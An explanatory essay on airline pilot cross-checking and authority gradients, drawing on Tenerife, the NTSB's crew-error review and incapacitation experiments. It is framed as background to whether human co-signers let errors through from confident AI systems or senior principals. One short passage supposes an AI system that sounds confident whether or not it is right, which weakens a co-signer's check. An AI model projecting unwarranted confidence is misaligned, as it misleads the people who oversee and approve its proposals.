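# Cross-checking between pilots and whether human co-signers defer to confident AI systems or senior people

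## What does the second pilot check, and what is an authority gradient?

In cross-checking, each of an airliner's two pilots watches the other's work and speaks up when something looks wrong. The captain has final legal authority over the flight. The first officer, or co-pilot, ranks lower but is qualified to fly the aircraft from take-off to landing. Airlines carry two pilots to share the work and in case one falls ill. They also do it because every pilot eventually mis-sets an instrument or mishears a controller, and a second pilot may catch the mistake.

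At any moment, one of the two pilots is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. The captain and first officer usually swap these roles from one flight to the next, so the first officer spends roughly half of their flights together checking the captain, who stays in command throughout.

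Pilots used to call the second role "pilot not flying". In *AC 120-71A* (2003), a guidance document for airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained why it preferred "pilot monitoring". The old name left out the job of watching, and accident data and studies of crews had shown how much depends on it.

### One approach to landing

In this example, the captain is flying an ordinary approach with the autopilot on, and the first officer is monitoring. As the aircraft descends, a radio beam from the runway, called the glide slope, marks the correct path down. The routine below follows the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), which is advisory. Each airline writes its own version.

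The pilots first check their settings. Each has an altimeter, which calculates height from air pressure, and must set it to the pressure at the airport. A wrong setting gives a wrong height, so the FAA wants both pilots to agree aloud whenever the same value goes into two instruments. It asks for a stricter check before departure, when one pilot programs the navigation computer and the other independently confirms the entries. A check is independent here if its chance of missing an error does not depend on what the first person concluded. A first officer comes close to this by working from the flight plan to the screen, but not by looking at the captain's entry and finding it plausible.

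Next, the first officer checks that the autopilot's mode matches what the aircraft should be doing, and tells the captain if it doesn't. A small display shows which mode is steering the aircraft, but pilots sometimes misread it or forget what they selected.

When the aircraft meets the glide slope, the captain calls for the landing gear, and the first officer acknowledges the command and moves the lever. The crew then runs the before-landing checklist to catch anything they forgot. One pilot reads out each item, and the other looks at the control and answers. The FAA warns that crew members may see what they expect to see. It wants both pilots to answer for the gear and the flaps (the wing surfaces that let an aircraft fly slowly). It also prefers answers that give the actual position of a switch or lever, because "set" or "checked" is less informative and gives the other pilot less to verify.

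Suppose the aircraft now drifts above the beam. The instrument shows the drift on a scale of dots, and the first officer says "one dot high". The captain answers "correcting" and brings the aircraft back down to the path. This callout is a mild challenge, which is a spoken objection or question about what another crew member is doing or failing to do. The answer matters as much as the callout, because a captain who stays silent may be overloaded or unconscious. In the FAA's example, if the captain does not respond to two challenges in a row and safety requires it, the first officer says "I have control, going around" and takes over as pilot flying. Going around means abandoning the landing, adding power and climbing away for another attempt.

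The choice to land or go around is the last one on which the two pilots check each other. According to an older FAA notice to its inspectors, the safest approach descends at a constant angle and rate and ends near the touchdown point. Airlines turn this into limits on speed, rate of descent and configuration at set heights, and a crew outside the limits should go around. In cloud there is also a minimum height at which the pilot flying must either see the runway environment or climb. The first officer watches the numbers and calls them out. Because the procedure sets the threshold and the words, a junior pilot doesn't have to invent an objection on the spot, but must still be willing to speak up.

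### The gradient between the seats

An authority gradient is the difference in rank, experience and standing between two people who work together. It is steep when one of them dominates and shallow when the difference is small. *Authority Gradients* (2024), an article in SKYbrary, an online encyclopaedia of aviation safety, counts perceived differences as well as established ones, and traces authority to ability and force of character as well as to rank and role. In its example, an authoritarian captain misunderstands the altitude that a controller has cleared the flight to, and a passive first officer hesitates to correct the captain. The aircraft ends up at the wrong altitude, although the first officer may have known the right one.

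Writers usually credit the idea to Elwyn Edwards, a human-factors researcher who wrote of a "trans-cockpit authority gradient". It is unclear when Edwards first used the term. Luva and Naweed (2023), in *King of the castle*, a study of power among railway staff, give 1988, but they take the reference from a 1992 paper by Alkov and colleagues. There is weaker evidence from a pilots' forum thread, *Trans-cockpit authority gradient* (2023), where a researcher asking for help had seen citations to both 1975 and 1988 but had not found the original. The date determines whether the idea came before or after the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which pilots now commonly use to illustrate it.

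The term later entered medicine through the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, according to *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*. Railway investigators also use it. *Authority gradients between team workers in the rail environment*, a 2021 review by Luva and Naweed, covers the derailment at Waterfall in Australia, where a train took a 60 km/h curve at 117 km/h and seven people died. The driver had probably suffered a cardiac arrest. The inquiry examined why the guard had not stopped the train, and it named the authority gradient between driver and guard as a contributing factor. If the inquiry was right, a gradient can keep a junior person from acting even when the senior person can no longer object.

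"Gradient" suggests a single slope, but at least four things go into it, and they can come apart.

Legal command is the simplest form of authority in the cockpit. The captain holds it, and the first officer has none while the captain is fit to fly.

Experience is separate from rank, though the senior pilot usually has more of both. In 2013 an ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, bounced repeatedly on landing at Rome and lost its landing gear. The captain had 9,607 hours on the type and the first officer had 14, and SKYbrary's summary of the accident attributes the extremely steep authority gradient to that difference. An experience gap may make the junior pilot reluctant to speak, and it may also leave them with less to say. *Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that Beveridge and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found evidence that captains detect errors at a higher rate than first officers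 do. They treated workload, relative expertise and relative status as distinct influences on monitoring.

Milanovich and colleagues (1998) tested whether status affects how pilots are judged when experience is equal. According to Psych Safety's summary in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, the researchers gave student aviators identical biographies of two colleagues, one labelled pilot and the other copilot. The students rated both on competence, intelligence, leadership, verbal ability and teaching ability, the last of which has nothing to do with who commands a flight. They rated the pilot higher, so the label alone was enough to change the ratings, at least among students judging people on paper. Holding the controls also seems to confer some status. Beveridge and colleagues concluded that a first officer may face two obstacles in challenging a captain who is flying, the captain's rank and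 the deference given to whoever has the controls.

The last contributor to the authority gradient is power over a career. At a large airline, a union may protect a first officer from a tyrannical captain, but the captain's criticism can still reach the chief pilot. In a small company, the captain may also decide the first officer's pay, bonus or continued employment. James Albright, a retired US Air Force pilot, describes these pressures in Aviation Week's *Being a Better Captain, Part 2*. He also describes an awkward case in which the first officer for the day heads the flight department and writes the captain's annual evaluation. The captain has legal command, but a mechanic with a question still goes to the department head.

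Most people who teach the subject think that removing the gradient altogether would not solve the problem. Cortés (2008), in *CRM Leadership & Followership 2.0*, a university teaching text, warns that two equally senior pilots are prone to discovering in the air that each thought the other had done the walk-around inspection. Albright describes two colleagues who both disliked confrontation and settled everything by asking what the other wanted. They flew to Africa and found that they didn't have enough fuel for the next leg because each had assumed the other had arranged it. Both writers want a captain who clearly has the final say and who asks for objections. These are judgements based on cases and long experience, and nobody has measured how steep the gradient should be.

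The authority gradient is hard to measure because it has no unit, so researchers have to measure a stand-in. Alkov and colleagues used rank, and found that errors occurred more often when the gap in rank between helicopter pilots and their co-pilots was wider. But a wide gap in rank normally comes with a wide gap in experience, so we can't tell from this correlation whether the co-pilots kept quiet or knew less.

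### Noticing, speaking and being heeded

To stop an error, the second person must notice it, say so, and then be heeded.

An old Pan American story shows the steps separately. It comes from Robert Gandt's book *Skygods*, as retold by Albright, and has surely been embellished over time. In 1971 Jim Wood, newly trained as a first officer on the Boeing 707, flew to Honolulu with a famously imperious captain. At 1,500 feet above the airport, the captain had still not called for the landing gear. Wood said nothing then or at 1,000 feet, and finally asked at 600 feet whether the captain wanted the gear down. The captain snapped that he would say when he wanted it, then ordered it down about two and a half seconds later. Wood had noticed the problem in good time, and the captain acted almost as soon as he spoke up. The delay came from Wood's silence, which lasted 900 feet, or more than a minute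 at a normal rate of descent. Three days later the chief pilot asked Wood whether he wanted to keep his job, and told him to keep his mouth shut.

Noticing errors is hard. The FAA points out that people watch poorly for errors that seldom occur, that both boredom and overwork can degrade monitoring, and that pilots often do not know when their attention has slipped. People can also fail to heed a warning they have heard. Near Gunnedah in Australia, the second person in the cab of a freight train warned the driver several times about a stop signal ahead. The driver acknowledged the warnings but drove past the signal while another train approached from the opposite direction.

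The chance that the check works is the product of the three chances:

P(error stopped) = P(notices) × P(speaks, having noticed) × P(heeded, having spoken)

In an invented example, a first officer notices 90% of a captain's serious errors, mentions 70% of those, and is heeded 80% of the time. Out of 100 errors, the first officer notices 90 and mentions 63, and the captain corrects about 50. Each step works well over half the time, but about half the errors still go uncorrected. Better instruments that let the first officer notice every error would raise the number corrected only to 56, while training that raised the rate of speaking up from 70% to 90% would raise it to about 65. Airlines later built such training, called crew resource management (CRM), which teaches crews to share information and question one another.

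A steep gradient can lower any of the three numbers. Lack of experience lowers the first, fear for a career lowers the second, and a captain's low opinion of the junior pilot lowers the third. These problems have different remedies, but a count of errors that first officers failed to stop doesn't show which one was responsible. The takeover rule partly avoids the third step, since a first officer who has taken control no longer needs the captain's agreement. But taking control requires far more nerve than saying "one dot high".

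### From first officer to co-signer

Many organisations outside aviation rely on a second person more formally, as a co-signer who must approve someone else's decision before it can take effect. Examples include a finance officer who must countersign a payment ordered by the chief executive, and an employee who must approve each payment that an AI system proposes. In the first example, the finance officer is checking their own principal, meaning a person on whose behalf, or under whose authority, an employee or an AI system acts.

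In principle, a co-signer is better placed than a first officer to stop a mistake, because the decision can't go ahead until the co-signer signs, whereas a flight continues if the first officer says nothing. But co-signers who sign out of habit or deference lose that advantage, and they still have to notice that something is wrong and be willing to say no.

The authority gradient is different with an AI system, which has no legal command and cannot dismiss anyone. But the system may have a better record than the co-signer on the task and may sound confident whether or not it is right, and the co-signer's employer may have made it clear that approvals should be quick. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, might also make the co-signer less likely to notice errors, even without any deference to rank. Would a co-signer let errors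 through from a confident AI system or a senior principal, as first officers have done with captains, and for the same reasons?

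## Did deference cause the Tenerife collision?

On 27 March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing towards it on the same foggy runway. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history. People usually blame deference, saying that a famous captain started to take off without permission and his crew were too intimidated to stop him. A contributor to *Tenerife crash*, a thread on a pilots' forum, argues that the KLM flight engineer understood the danger and could have prevented the collision, and calls the accident "a textbook CRM case".

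The story is right that the captain took off without clearance and dismissed a question from the flight engineer. But the recording doesn't show why the first officer didn't object a second time, and he may have made the same mistake as the captain.

### Delay, cloud and a legal limit

Both crews were flying to Las Palmas, on the neighbouring island of Gran Canaria, when a bomb exploded in the terminal there and the authorities closed the airport. They and much of the other traffic went to Los Rodeos, on Tenerife, instead. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway there, so departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway.

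The KLM captain was short of time. The FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, which quotes the Spanish investigation at length, reports that the Netherlands had recently tightened its limits on crews' working hours. Captains used to have wide discretion to extend the day. Under the new rules they could be prosecuted for exceeding the limit, which had become too complicated to calculate in the cockpit. The captain radioed KLM's operations office in Amsterdam, which told him there would probably be no problem if he took off before a certain time.

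He also took on 55,500 litres of fuel for a flight of about 25 minutes. Investigators believed he wanted to avoid a long wait for fuel at Las Palmas. The refuelling held up the Pan Am aircraft too, because it could not get past.

Meanwhile the weather was getting worse. The "fog" at Los Rodeos was mostly low cloud blowing across a high airfield, so visibility could change from moment to moment. Runway visibility fell from at least 2 kilometres to 300 metres in twelve minutes, with the drop ending about five minutes before the collision. SmartCockpit's *Hurry Up Syndrom*, an article on schedule pressure, quotes the captain from the cockpit recording: "Hurry, or else it [the weather] will close again completely".

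The recording supports the claim that the KLM captain was in a hurry. The idea that hurry made him forget the clearance is only an inference, though a reasonable one. The Spanish investigators listed time pressure among the factors that "possibly contributed" to the collision.

### How steep was the gradient?

A 747 of that period had two pilots and a flight engineer, who sat behind them and looked after the engines and other systems.

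| KLM crew member | Total flying hours | Hours on the 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Captain Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten | 11,700 | 1,545 |
| First officer Klaas Meurs | 9,200 | 95 |
| Flight engineer Willem Schreuder | 17,031 | 543 |

Meurs had nearly four-fifths as many total flying hours as the captain, but the captain had sixteen times as many on the 747. The captain was also KLM's chief flight instructor and had recently carried out the check that qualified Meurs to fly the aircraft.

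Although Schreuder ranked below both pilots, he raised the last question before the crash. He had more flying hours than either of them and more than five times as many hours on the 747 as Meurs. His question fits the idea that experience makes it easier to speak up, but he also had less to do at that moment than the pilots did.

These figures show that Meurs had reasons to defer. They can't show that he did.

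### The last seventy seconds

The FAA and NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes* both reproduce the official transcript in edited form. By 17:05 the KLM aircraft had taxied to the far end of the runway and turned around. The Pan Am aircraft was somewhere ahead of it in the cloud, with its crew looking for their exit. The controller could not see either aircraft and had no ground radar.

At this point, the KLM crew had neither of the two clearances they needed to take off. The air traffic control (ATC) clearance gives the route to fly once the aircraft is airborne, and the take-off clearance allows the aircraft to start its take-off.

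At 17:05:41, Meurs said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance," apparently because the captain had started to advance the throttles. The captain replied, "No, I know that. Go ahead, ask." At this point the check worked as intended. Meurs noticed the problem and said so directly, and the captain stopped.

Meurs then told the tower that they were ready for take-off and waiting for their ATC clearance. The controller gave them only a route clearance, but it included the words "right turn after takeoff". The captain said "Yes" as the message ended. Meurs began to read the route back, as a pilot must. About a second and a half later, the captain released the brakes. He said, "Let's go ... check thrust."

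This was Meurs's next chance to stop the take-off. He could have broken off the read-back or ended it by asking for take-off clearance. Instead, he continued it for almost seven seconds after the brakes were released, and finished with a phrase usually transcribed as "we're now at takeoff", though he may have said "taking off". Neither phrase was standard, and the controller seems to have taken it to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting.

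The controller said "Okay", paused, and added, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you." Alarmed, the Pan Am crew said at the same moment that they were still taxiing down the runway. Because both transmissions were on one frequency, the KLM crew heard a shrill noise for three or four seconds. Either message would have given the KLM pilots a reason to close the throttles if one of them had made it out.

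The radio then cleared. At 17:06:25 the controller asked the Pan Am crew to report when they were off the runway, and they said they would. Both messages were audible in the KLM cockpit and showed that the runway was still occupied. Seven seconds after the controller's request began, Schreuder asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain did not understand him, so Schreuder asked again, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered, "Oh, yes."

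The transcript marks that answer as emphatic. The Dutch word was *jawel*, which people use to contradict a negative question, so some of the emphasis comes from the word itself. The captain still gave an unqualified assurance about something he could not see.

The transcript contains no further objection. About eight seconds later Meurs called "V1", the speed beyond which a crew normally continues the takeoff because the aircraft can no longer stop on the remaining runway. The captain pulled the nose up early to try to clear the other aircraft, but the two collided about four seconds after Meurs's call.

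A rough calculation suggests that one more objection might have prevented the collision, if someone had acted on it at once. The KLM aircraft reached about 140 knots roughly 30 seconds after its engines began to speed up. If it accelerated steadily, it was doing about 100 knots when the captain answered Schreuder, and was some 750 metres from the point of impact. With two seconds to react and firm braking of 3 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 660 metres to stop. Another two seconds of discussion would have used up the margin, and a wet runway might have too.

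### Three official readings

Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), attributed the fundamental cause entirely to the KLM captain's actions. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when the Pan Am crew reported they were still on the runway, and told his flight engineer that the runway was clear. Contributing factors included duty-time pressure, weather, overlapping transmissions, non-standard language, traffic congestion and the Pan Am crew's failure to leave the runway at the third exit.

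Neither list includes the crew's deference. The Spanish investigators raised it cautiously, and only in their discussion of human factors. In a passage that the FAA quotes, they wrote that Meurs and Schreuder made no further objection, "perhaps influenced by" the captain's great prestige, which made such an error hard to imagine. The notes to *Thảm họa sân bay Tenerife*, a Vietnamese-language reference article on the disaster, quote another passage, which says that the circumstances "could have induced the co-pilot not to ask any questions". All three men had died, so the investigators could not ask them, but later retellings have tended to leave out the "perhaps".

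A mistranslation has also made the captain look worse. In the first English version of the Spanish report, he continued "on learning" that the Pan Am aircraft was on the runway, which implies that he knew. According to *Editor's Notes*, a list of corrections from the Spanish authorities, the line should say he continued "when PANAM reported" it, which leaves open whether he heard the report. The FAA's account still has the old wording in its opening summary.

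The Dutch civil aviation service objected to the Spanish findings when they came out, calling them "very one-sided", according to Time's *A chilling plane crash report*. The forum thread reproduces what it describes as extracts from the Dutch director general's conclusions to the Netherlands inquiry. In them, the director general argued that the overlapping transmissions had destroyed "both vital messages" for the KLM crew, and that the primary cause lay in a radio system with no protection against such failures. The extracts are second-hand, but they fit the known Dutch position, which emphasised a mutual misunderstanding between the crew and the tower. The Dutch did accept that the take-off was wrong. Their statement of cause, quoted in part in the Aviation Safety Network entry on the accident, refers to "the premature take-off of the KLM aircraft" and adds that the Pan Am aircraft had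 missed its exit.

Much of this dispute is about what Meurs heard during a few seconds of noise. The Spanish investigators said that the whistle made the tower's message less clear but not unintelligible. If that is right, Meurs may have heard the instruction to stand by and let the take-off continue, which would look a lot like deference. If the director general was right, Meurs heard "Okay" and then a squeal, and had no new reason to object. Both governments had an interest in where the blame fell, since the airline was Dutch and the controllers were Spanish. KLM eventually accepted responsibility and paid compensation, which settled who was liable but didn't establish what Meurs had heard.

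The third reading came from the US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), in its *Human Factors Report on the Tenerife Accident* (1977). The catalogue date must be wrong, since the report comments on the Spanish findings of October 1978. ALPA investigated for eighteen months and looked closely at what each man was able to attend to. It concluded that both pilots were under heavy demands as the visibility worsened, while Schreuder had finished his busiest work and had gone back to monitoring the instruments.

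ALPA also thought that none of the three had taken in the controller's request to the Pan Am crew to report clear. The controller had until then called that aircraft "Clipper 1736", using Pan Am's usual radio name, but this time he said "Papa Alpha 1736". A KLM pilot half listening for "Clipper" could easily have missed the message. The Pan Am crew gave no call sign in their reply, saying only that they would report when clear. Schreuder seems to have worked out from that reply alone that someone might still be on the runway.

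This is an opinion about what three men who died in the collision perceived, and the recording can't confirm it. It fits the order of events, since Schreuder spoke after the Pan Am reply and not after the controller's request. It could also explain why he spoke and Meurs didn't without assuming a difference in courage, because Schreuder had attention to spare and so was more likely to notice.

### Did Meurs defer, or did he agree?

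The case for deference begins with Meurs saying, less than half a minute before the brakes came off, that they lacked a clearance. He was an experienced pilot who knew that being given a route is not permission to take off. On this reading, when the captain, who was his examiner, started for a second time, Meurs could not bring himself to correct him twice in a minute, and told the tower "we're now at takeoff" in the hope that the controller would object for him.

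Meurs's words fit at least as well with him believing they had permission to take off. He had objected that they had no *ATC clearance*, and they had one by the time the captain released the brakes. The controller gave it in reply to a call saying they were ready for take-off, and his message mentioned take-off. If Meurs took it as permission to take off too, as the captain apparently did, he had nothing left to challenge. He would have said "we're now at takeoff" to report what they were doing, and the controller's "Okay" would have sounded like agreement.

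We can't tell from the phrase alone which reading is right. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them understood from it that the aircraft was taking off. If the first officer meant it as a warning, he worded it very obscurely, even though he had stated his previous objection plainly.

An answer from Meurs to Schreuder's question would be stronger evidence. If he said yes at the same moment as the captain, he could not have been taking his cue from the captain's reply, and he probably believed that the runway was clear. Some accounts say that they did answer together. The Museum of Flight's *The World's Worst Aircraft Disaster* says the two pilots answered "emphatically and in unison". But it is a popular retelling adapted from a storytelling session, and its clock times for these events are about half an hour earlier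 than the transcript's. Other teaching versions also contain errors. *Learning from the Tenerife Disaster*, a video from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, wrongly puts the death toll at 572.

The FAA and NOVA transcripts attribute the emphatic answer only to the captain. About a second and a half earlier, both record a "Yup" from an unidentified speaker in the Pan Am cockpit. Some later versions place that speaker in the KLM cockpit, but Pan Am seems more likely, because its captain had just said that he wanted to get out of there, and "Yup" is a natural reply. So there is no good evidence that Meurs answered Schreuder, and his silence could reflect either agreement or deference.

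If Meurs did agree, the failure at Tenerife was partly that the two pilots' judgments were not independent. He and the captain heard the same ambiguous clearance, the same "Okay" and the same squeal. A first officer with no fear of his captain could have made the same mistake, and a flatter authority gradient would not have helped. The Spanish investigators thought the crew had become so fixed on the thickening cloud that they were less able to take in what they heard, and that finishing a difficult turn at the end of the runway had brought sudden relief and a strong desire to take off. These pressures would have affected both pilots.

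The Pan Am crew were on the same frequency and saw the danger. According to the extracts from the Dutch director general, they broke in on the radio because their captain feared that the KLM crew might take the ATC clearance as a take-off clearance. The Pan Am crew had good reason to be alert, since they were on the runway, but their call shows that someone with a different view of the situation could notice the ambiguity.

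The Pan Am crew, by comparison, appear to have questioned things freely, but they still ended up in the wrong place. While they were taxiing, the captain thought the controller had told them to take the first exit, though the flight engineer had already said it was the third. The first officer asked again, and the controller answered, "The third one, sir, one, two, three". Nobody seems to have found this awkward. The crew then missed the third exit. The exits had no signs, visibility was very poor, and the third would have required an extremely sharp turn for a 747. As they rolled on, one of them wondered whether the controller was counting differently, but they did not check again. The Spanish investigators criticised them for this, but noted that it mattered little because they had never reported the runway clear.

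Schreuder's exchange is the best evidence for the usual story, because he raised a doubt, phrased as a question, and dropped it when the captain answered confidently. He may have deferred to rank, thinking it unacceptable to press the captain. He may also have been persuaded, since the captain was an expert and, for all Schreuder knew, had heard a message that Schreuder had missed. It is often sensible to believe someone who is usually right and sounds certain, but it was disastrous here because the captain had no better information than Schreuder did.

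The evidence makes it plausible that deference contributed to the accident but does not prove it. Deference is most plausible for Schreuder in the last twelve seconds and much less certain for Meurs. Tenerife helped persuade airlines to train crews to challenge their captains, and that training may have been a good idea whether or not Meurs was deferring. Researchers had to look at many accidents to find out how often crew members stay silent in such situations.

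The KLM crew could have checked with the tower, a safeguard that did not depend on anyone's rank. The controller knew that he had not cleared the KLM aircraft to take off and that the Pan Am crew had not reported the runway clear. Schreuder put his question to the captain, the person most likely to be mistaken, and nobody in the cockpit asked the tower.

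## How often do first officers let a captain's error pass?

Nobody knows the overall rate, because nobody counts the errors that first officers catch. When a first officer says the plane is too high and the captain corrects, the flight lands normally and no investigator hears about it. Researchers rely instead on accidents, simulator sessions and questionnaires, which all show that first officers sometimes fail to stop serious errors. It is much harder to tell whether they saw the error and kept quiet or never saw it.

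### Thirty-seven accidents

The most detailed count comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents. For *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), its staff began with the 293 accidents that US airlines had between 1978 and 1990 while operating under the rules for larger aircraft. They kept the 75 that had led to a major investigation, and then the 37 in which the NTSB had named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. (One of the 37 was officially an incident.)

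They then listed every time a crew member did something wrong, did something inadequately or failed to do something necessary. They took some of these errors from the accident reports and found others by comparing the cockpit recording with the airline's written procedures. For example, they counted an error if the procedures required the monitoring pilot to call out excessive speed, the aircraft was too fast and the recording contained no callout.

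The list came to 302 errors, with a median of seven per accident. Of these, 232 were mistakes in their own right, which the NTSB called primary errors. The other 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake, and at least one of them occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers made 54 of the 70, captains ten and flight engineers six. Most of the unchallenged mistakes were serious, since the NTSB had already named 53 of them as causes of the accident and another 12 as contributing factors.

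Some kinds of error got through much more often than others.

| Type of primary error | Number | Known to have gone unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical decision (e.g. not abandoning a bad approach) | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Situational awareness (e.g. descending too early) | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedural (e.g. skipping a checklist) | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| All others | 43 | 9 | 21% |
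| Total | 232 | 70 | 30% |

These shares are minimums. The other 162 errors include some for which there was too little evidence to tell whether the crew challenged them. When one failure to challenge applied to several similar errors made at nearly the same moment, the NTSB linked it to only one of them.

The NTSB's sample contains only accidents, so its figure of 31 out of 37 (84%) is not the rate at which first officers fail to challenge errors. Suppose that first officers caught 99 of every 100 serious errors. Those 99 flights would land safely, and nearly every accident in the sample would still involve an error that the first officer had failed to challenge. The NTSB could have found much the same proportion whether first officers miss many errors or very few.

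Accident samples therefore leave out cases in which the co-pilot's check was slow but worked. *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (Foushee, 1984) describes one from a confidential reporting system. A captain climbed through an assigned altitude of 21,000 feet. The co-pilot mentioned it too quietly to be heard, then mentioned it again and pointed at the altimeter, and the captain descended. The co-pilot described the captain as very approachable and blamed the delay on co-pilots' common habit of double-checking everything before speaking.

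Hindsight is another problem. The study manager classified the errors knowing that every one of these flights had ended badly, while a first officer watching an approach get a little too fast may have had good reason to expect the captain to fix it.

The ten failures by captains show that people can also defer to someone junior. Three of them come from a collision at Detroit in 1990, when a DC-9 taxied onto an active runway in poor visibility. The first officer had falsely told the captain that he knew the airport, and had exaggerated his military record. He then gave wrong directions as if he knew the way, and misreported the aircraft's position to the controller. The captain had all the legal authority but let this pass, which the NTSB called "a virtual reversal of roles".

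### Why a missing action is hard to challenge

Captains made 49 of the 51 tactical decision errors. Of the 28 that went unchallenged, 20 were failures to act. Typically, the captain continued the landing when a go-around was needed.

In one sequence on the NTSB's list, several errors built up. The captain did not stabilise the approach speed, and did not go around when the aircraft needed too steep a descent to stay on the glide slope. The first officer said nothing, and did not make the callouts due at 1,000 and 500 feet. The captain continued even after an automatic warning that the ground was too close. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast, and the first officer did not challenge that either.

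When a captain fails to act, the first officer has no particular moment to object, as there usually is when a captain does something wrong, such as moving a hand to the wrong lever. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), the letter that sent the findings to the FAA, points out that there may be seconds or even minutes in which the captain could still act. The first officer may therefore wait, hoping that the captain is about to do so. Waiting one more second is nearly always reasonable, but by the time it is obvious that the captain won't act, there may be very little time left.

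The first officer also has to be confident that the decision is wrong. The NTSB contrasted failing to go around (abandon a landing) with forgetting to switch on the transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar. No captain will argue about the transponder, but telling a captain to go around means disputing their judgement, and they may hear it as a challenge to their authority.

The NTSB's own numbers give this persuasive account only weak support. Across all types of error, 32% of failures to act (39 of 123) went unchallenged, only slightly more than the 28% of wrong actions (31 of 109). The forgotten transponder is itself a failure to act, yet it is easy to challenge. Whether the error is one of judgement seems to matter more. Crews are known to have let 55% of bad decisions pass, but only 15% of procedural slips.

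The count of omissions also depends on how the errors were worded. If an accident report blamed a captain for "continuation of the descent", the NTSB's staff reworded this as a failure to go around, so continuing with an existing plan always counted as an omission. The rule is sensible, but it means that a "failure to act" here is a failure to change the plan.

Airlines set limits on speed and descent at certain heights to give first officers a definite moment to challenge the captain, but the limits are not enough. Captains who were flying failed to go around 16 times in ten of the accidents, and in eight of those cases the approach was already outside the limits.

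### Who was at the controls

In 30 of the 37 accidents, or 81%, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring, compared with about half of ordinary flights. Some of the gap arises because captains steer the aircraft on the ground, may keep bad-weather landings for themselves, and took over during the accident sequence in three cases. The NTSB set aside the 22 accidents where factors like these might have mattered. Captains were flying in 13 of the other 15, but the NTSB still declined to draw any conclusion. If the two pilots had shared the flying equally, chance would produce at least 13 captains in about one of every 270 such samples.

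Later and larger samples mostly show the same pattern. Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*, analysed 841 accidents and serious incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020. Significantly more happened with the captain flying than with the first officer flying, and significantly more people died in those accidents and incidents. The captain's share rose over the period. They also cite a 1999 analysis of 221 US incidents, in which the captain was flying in 64%, and a smaller study of 50 major US accidents from 1991 to 2010 that found no association.

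This pattern could arise because first officers are worse at stopping captains than captains are at stopping first officers, or because flying the aircraft leaves a captain with less attention for running the flight. In a NASA simulator experiment cited by the NTSB, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying. If workload explains the pattern, captains make worse decisions when they fly, and their first officers may not be deferring at all.

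The review by Beveridge and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. One result, from a 2010 study, is evidence that rank isn't the only cause. According to Werfelman, captains and first officers were equally unlikely to challenge errors made by the pilot monitoring. A captain has no superior in the cockpit to fear, so something else must have kept the captains quiet, and the reviewers suggested that whoever is flying is too busy to check the other pilot. But because this result concerns pilots who were flying, it doesn't show that a monitoring first officer is as willing to challenge an error as a monitoring captain. A 1998 study in the same review found that monitoring pilots were more assertive about an outside threat than about the flying pilot's error, which awkwardness explains more easily than workload does.

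The best test of monitoring pilots is a simulator experiment by Behrend and Dehais, published in 2020 and summarised by Becker and Ayton. Sixty-two airline pilots flew an approach with a tailwind for which company rules required a go-around, but only about half chose to go around. Among the pilots flying, captains and first officers did not differ significantly. Among those monitoring, significantly more captains than first officers started a go-around. This looks like deference, because first officers seem to have judged the situation about as well as captains when the decision was theirs, and to have acted less often only when acting meant overruling the other pilot. But dividing 62 pilots by rank and role makes small groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the captains and first officers who were flying.

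### Captains who stopped responding

In an experiment published in 1971, Harper, Kidera and Cullen asked airline captains to pretend to become incapacitated during a simulated approach in bad weather. At an agreed point, the captains quietly stopped doing their job, without slumping over the controls. According to Foushee, about 25% of the flights "hit the ground" because the first officer did not take over.

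Slow recognition may explain some of the crashes in this experiment, which people often cite as evidence of how strongly first officers defer. In a summary quoted in Don Norman's essay *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit*, the NTSB noted "a significant reluctance" to take control, but also that crews needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it. An aircraft 1,500 feet up on a normal approach reaches the ground in about two minutes, so some first officers may have crashed while they were still working out that anything was wrong.

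*Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in an international manual of aviation medicine, describes a later British study, published in 1984, in which an airline simulated more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations during routine pilot checks. Where nothing else had gone wrong with the aircraft, only one in 400 ended in a crash, a hundredth of the earlier rate. Training probably explains part of the improvement, since by then pilots were learning to suspect incapacitation after two unanswered calls. But these crews could also anticipate the incapacitation, and the manual assumes a rate of one in 100 for real flights. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?*, a popular article on cockpit hierarchy, also says that a repeat of the original experiment would be unlikely to go as badly today. The 25% figure describes crews of around 1970 and is not a sound estimate of the current rate.

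In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on approach to Hyannis, on Cape Cod, after its captain apparently became incapacitated. The captain, who died, was one of the airline's top executives, and the first officer was a new recruit still on probation. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts and got no reply. But this captain rarely replied to anyone, so his silence probably would not have alerted the first officer, the NTSB noted. Investigators thought the steep descent and high speed should have. A domineering captain can evidently make problems harder to notice as well as harder to mention, because the first officer gets used to signs that would otherwise be alarming.

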